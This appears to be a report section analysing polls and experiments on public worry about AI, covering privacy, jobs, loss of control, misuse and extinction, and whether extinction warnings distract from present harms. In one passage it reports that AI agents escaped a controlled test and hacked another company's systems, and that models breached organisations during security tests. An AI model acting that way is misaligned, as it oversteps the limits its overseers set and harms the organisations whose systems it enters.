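Worry about privacy persists among people who use AI regularly. Among heavy users, 69% expected AI to harm privacy, compared with 68% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Yet heavy users were much less likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country overall (29%, compared with 54% of non-users).

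Other surveys cover both control and at least one of the other worries, so the answers can be compared directly. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults, reported by Futurism, 71% worried that AI would put too many people permanently out of work, and 67% thought it would have consequences beyond human control. An article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that when voters had to choose which worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control.

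More recently, the Associated Press and NORC asked 2,140 adults about the government's priorities for AI. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and the same share wanted it to protect workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The table adds two earlier surveys that included privacy. Each row covers a different question, so figures are comparable only within a row.

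| Survey | Loss of control | Privacy | Misinformation | Crime or misuse | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2025: worries | 67% | – | – | – | 71% |
| Anthropic, late 2025: worries | 27% (rogue AI destroys civilisation) | Under 50% (surveillance) | 52% | – | 64% |
| Just Capital, August 2026: main concern of people who support a pause | 20% (combined with safety and harm) | 21% | – | – | 10% |
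| CBS News, September 2026: worries | Most people | – | – | More than for loss of control | – |
| AP-NORC, September 2026: government priorities | About 80% | – | – | – | About 80% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026: greater concern of two | 33% (autonomous agents) | – | – | 52% | – |

Control and jobs got similar results when pollsters used moderate wording and let people rate both. In the AP-NORC poll, where the two tied, respondents didn't call everything important. Only about half considered promoting innovation very or extremely important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Privacy is missing from most rows, so its rank relative to control is far less certain than that of jobs.

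People worry more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a survey of 2,051 adults, found the same order without making respondents choose between the two. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others.

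Studies with longer lists of concerns had similar results. In Travis M.'s *What’s scaring people about AI?*, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest among sixteen concerns, and none of these requires a machine to disobey anyone. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which used open-ended answers, the main reasons people gave for calling AI unsafe were inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little control and regulation. Here too, "control" could mean control of companies rather than machines.

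If alignment means obeying the user, the 52% in Quinnipiac's poll don't show any interest in it. They may if it means following society's values, because a system that willingly helps a scammer isn't following those values.

Many people say they worry about control of AI when a survey doesn't ask them to weigh it against other concerns. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about this in July and August 2025, with 28% "somewhat" concerned and 41% very or extremely concerned. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. At least 21% must have expected both (69.5 + 51.7 − 100). "Unintended" describes misalignment well, but it also covers side effects of AI that works as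 planned, such as criminals abusing a drug that AI discovered.

In Britain, too, recent polling has concentrated on jobs. Desmarais (2026), in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, describes a King's College London survey of over 4,500 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom worried that AI would destroy more jobs than it creates. The researchers described the mood as more fearful than excited. A company can replace its staff with AI that follows every instruction, so this fear is weak evidence of how Britons feel about AI that disobeys.

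### Polls after the incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July.

Several polls in September found widespread fear of dangerous AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These polls were taken after the incidents, and without earlier answers to the same questions, it isn't possible to tell whether the incidents changed opinion.

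The rising figures in three surveys from 2023 to 2026 are not evidence of a trend, because each survey asked about a different fear. The Sentience Institute found in 2023 that 48% of Americans were concerned that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Verasight's 69% in 2025 was about domination by AI, and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 was about a potential threat to human survival. In the same 2023 survey, concern was 52% when the statement mentioned only the "possibility" that AI would end the human race. A change in wording alone therefore came with a 4-point difference, as large as the apparent rise between 2025 and 2026.

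Quinnipiac did repeat one question word for word, about whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives.

| Date | More good | More harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 34% | 53% | 13% |

The large increase came before the incidents, according to trend figures in the March Quinnipiac University Poll. Much of it came from people making up their minds, since the share without an opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4. The March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*), so the 2-point fall by September could easily be due to chance. If the incidents made people more pessimistic about AI in their daily lives, the effect was too small for these polls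 to detect or had faded by September.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of 1,277 adults in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since March. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone could easily produce a gap of almost 4 points, which is larger than this rise. The August poll also came after the first disclosures, so it doesn't show what people thought before them. By September people had heard other alarming news, including an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the danger of human extinction and calls from major AI companies for a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed.

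Polls from February and September are also not good evidence of a change in opinion about the pace of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% gave that answer in February, and 64% told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too fast. However, 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, whereas nearly everybody in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Excluding the unsure respondents would raise Pew's figure to 75% and suggest a fall of 11 points between the polls.

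The Annenberg surveys could provide a better baseline. Their second round ended on 19 July, and OpenAI's August report on the incident says the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had likely played a role. Between the two rounds, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be due to chance. Interviewing the same people again would show whether individuals had changed their minds since, but the question is about AI in general. No pollster seems to have asked an identically worded question about loss of control before and after the incidents.

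### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Some critics fear that dramatic warnings about uncontrollable AI make people worry less about existing problems, such as privacy and discrimination by biased software. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities.

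Different groups of participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then compared the groups' concerns. If headlines about catastrophic risk distracted people from immediate harms, those who read them should have worried less about such harms than other participants did.

Headlines about catastrophic AI risks increased concern about those risks without reducing concern about current harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so the study would probably have detected a large drop in concern about current harms, but it could have missed a very small one.

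Reading headlines in a survey is a weaker test than months of news coverage. Politicians and funders also face limits that ordinary readers don't. A person can worry about both extinction and privacy, but research money spent on one can't be spent on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

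The experiments also matter for interpreting forced-choice surveys, where everyone who switches to loss of control has to drop another answer. Privacy could therefore fall in the ranking even if nobody had become less worried about it.

Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that talking about jobs, relationships and mental health raises concern more than talking about extinction. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how quickly growth can accelerate, and don't see how extinction stories relate to their lives. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that immediate harms worry people more. It may also help explain why Americans in 2018 rated the AI failures that could kill the most people as least important.
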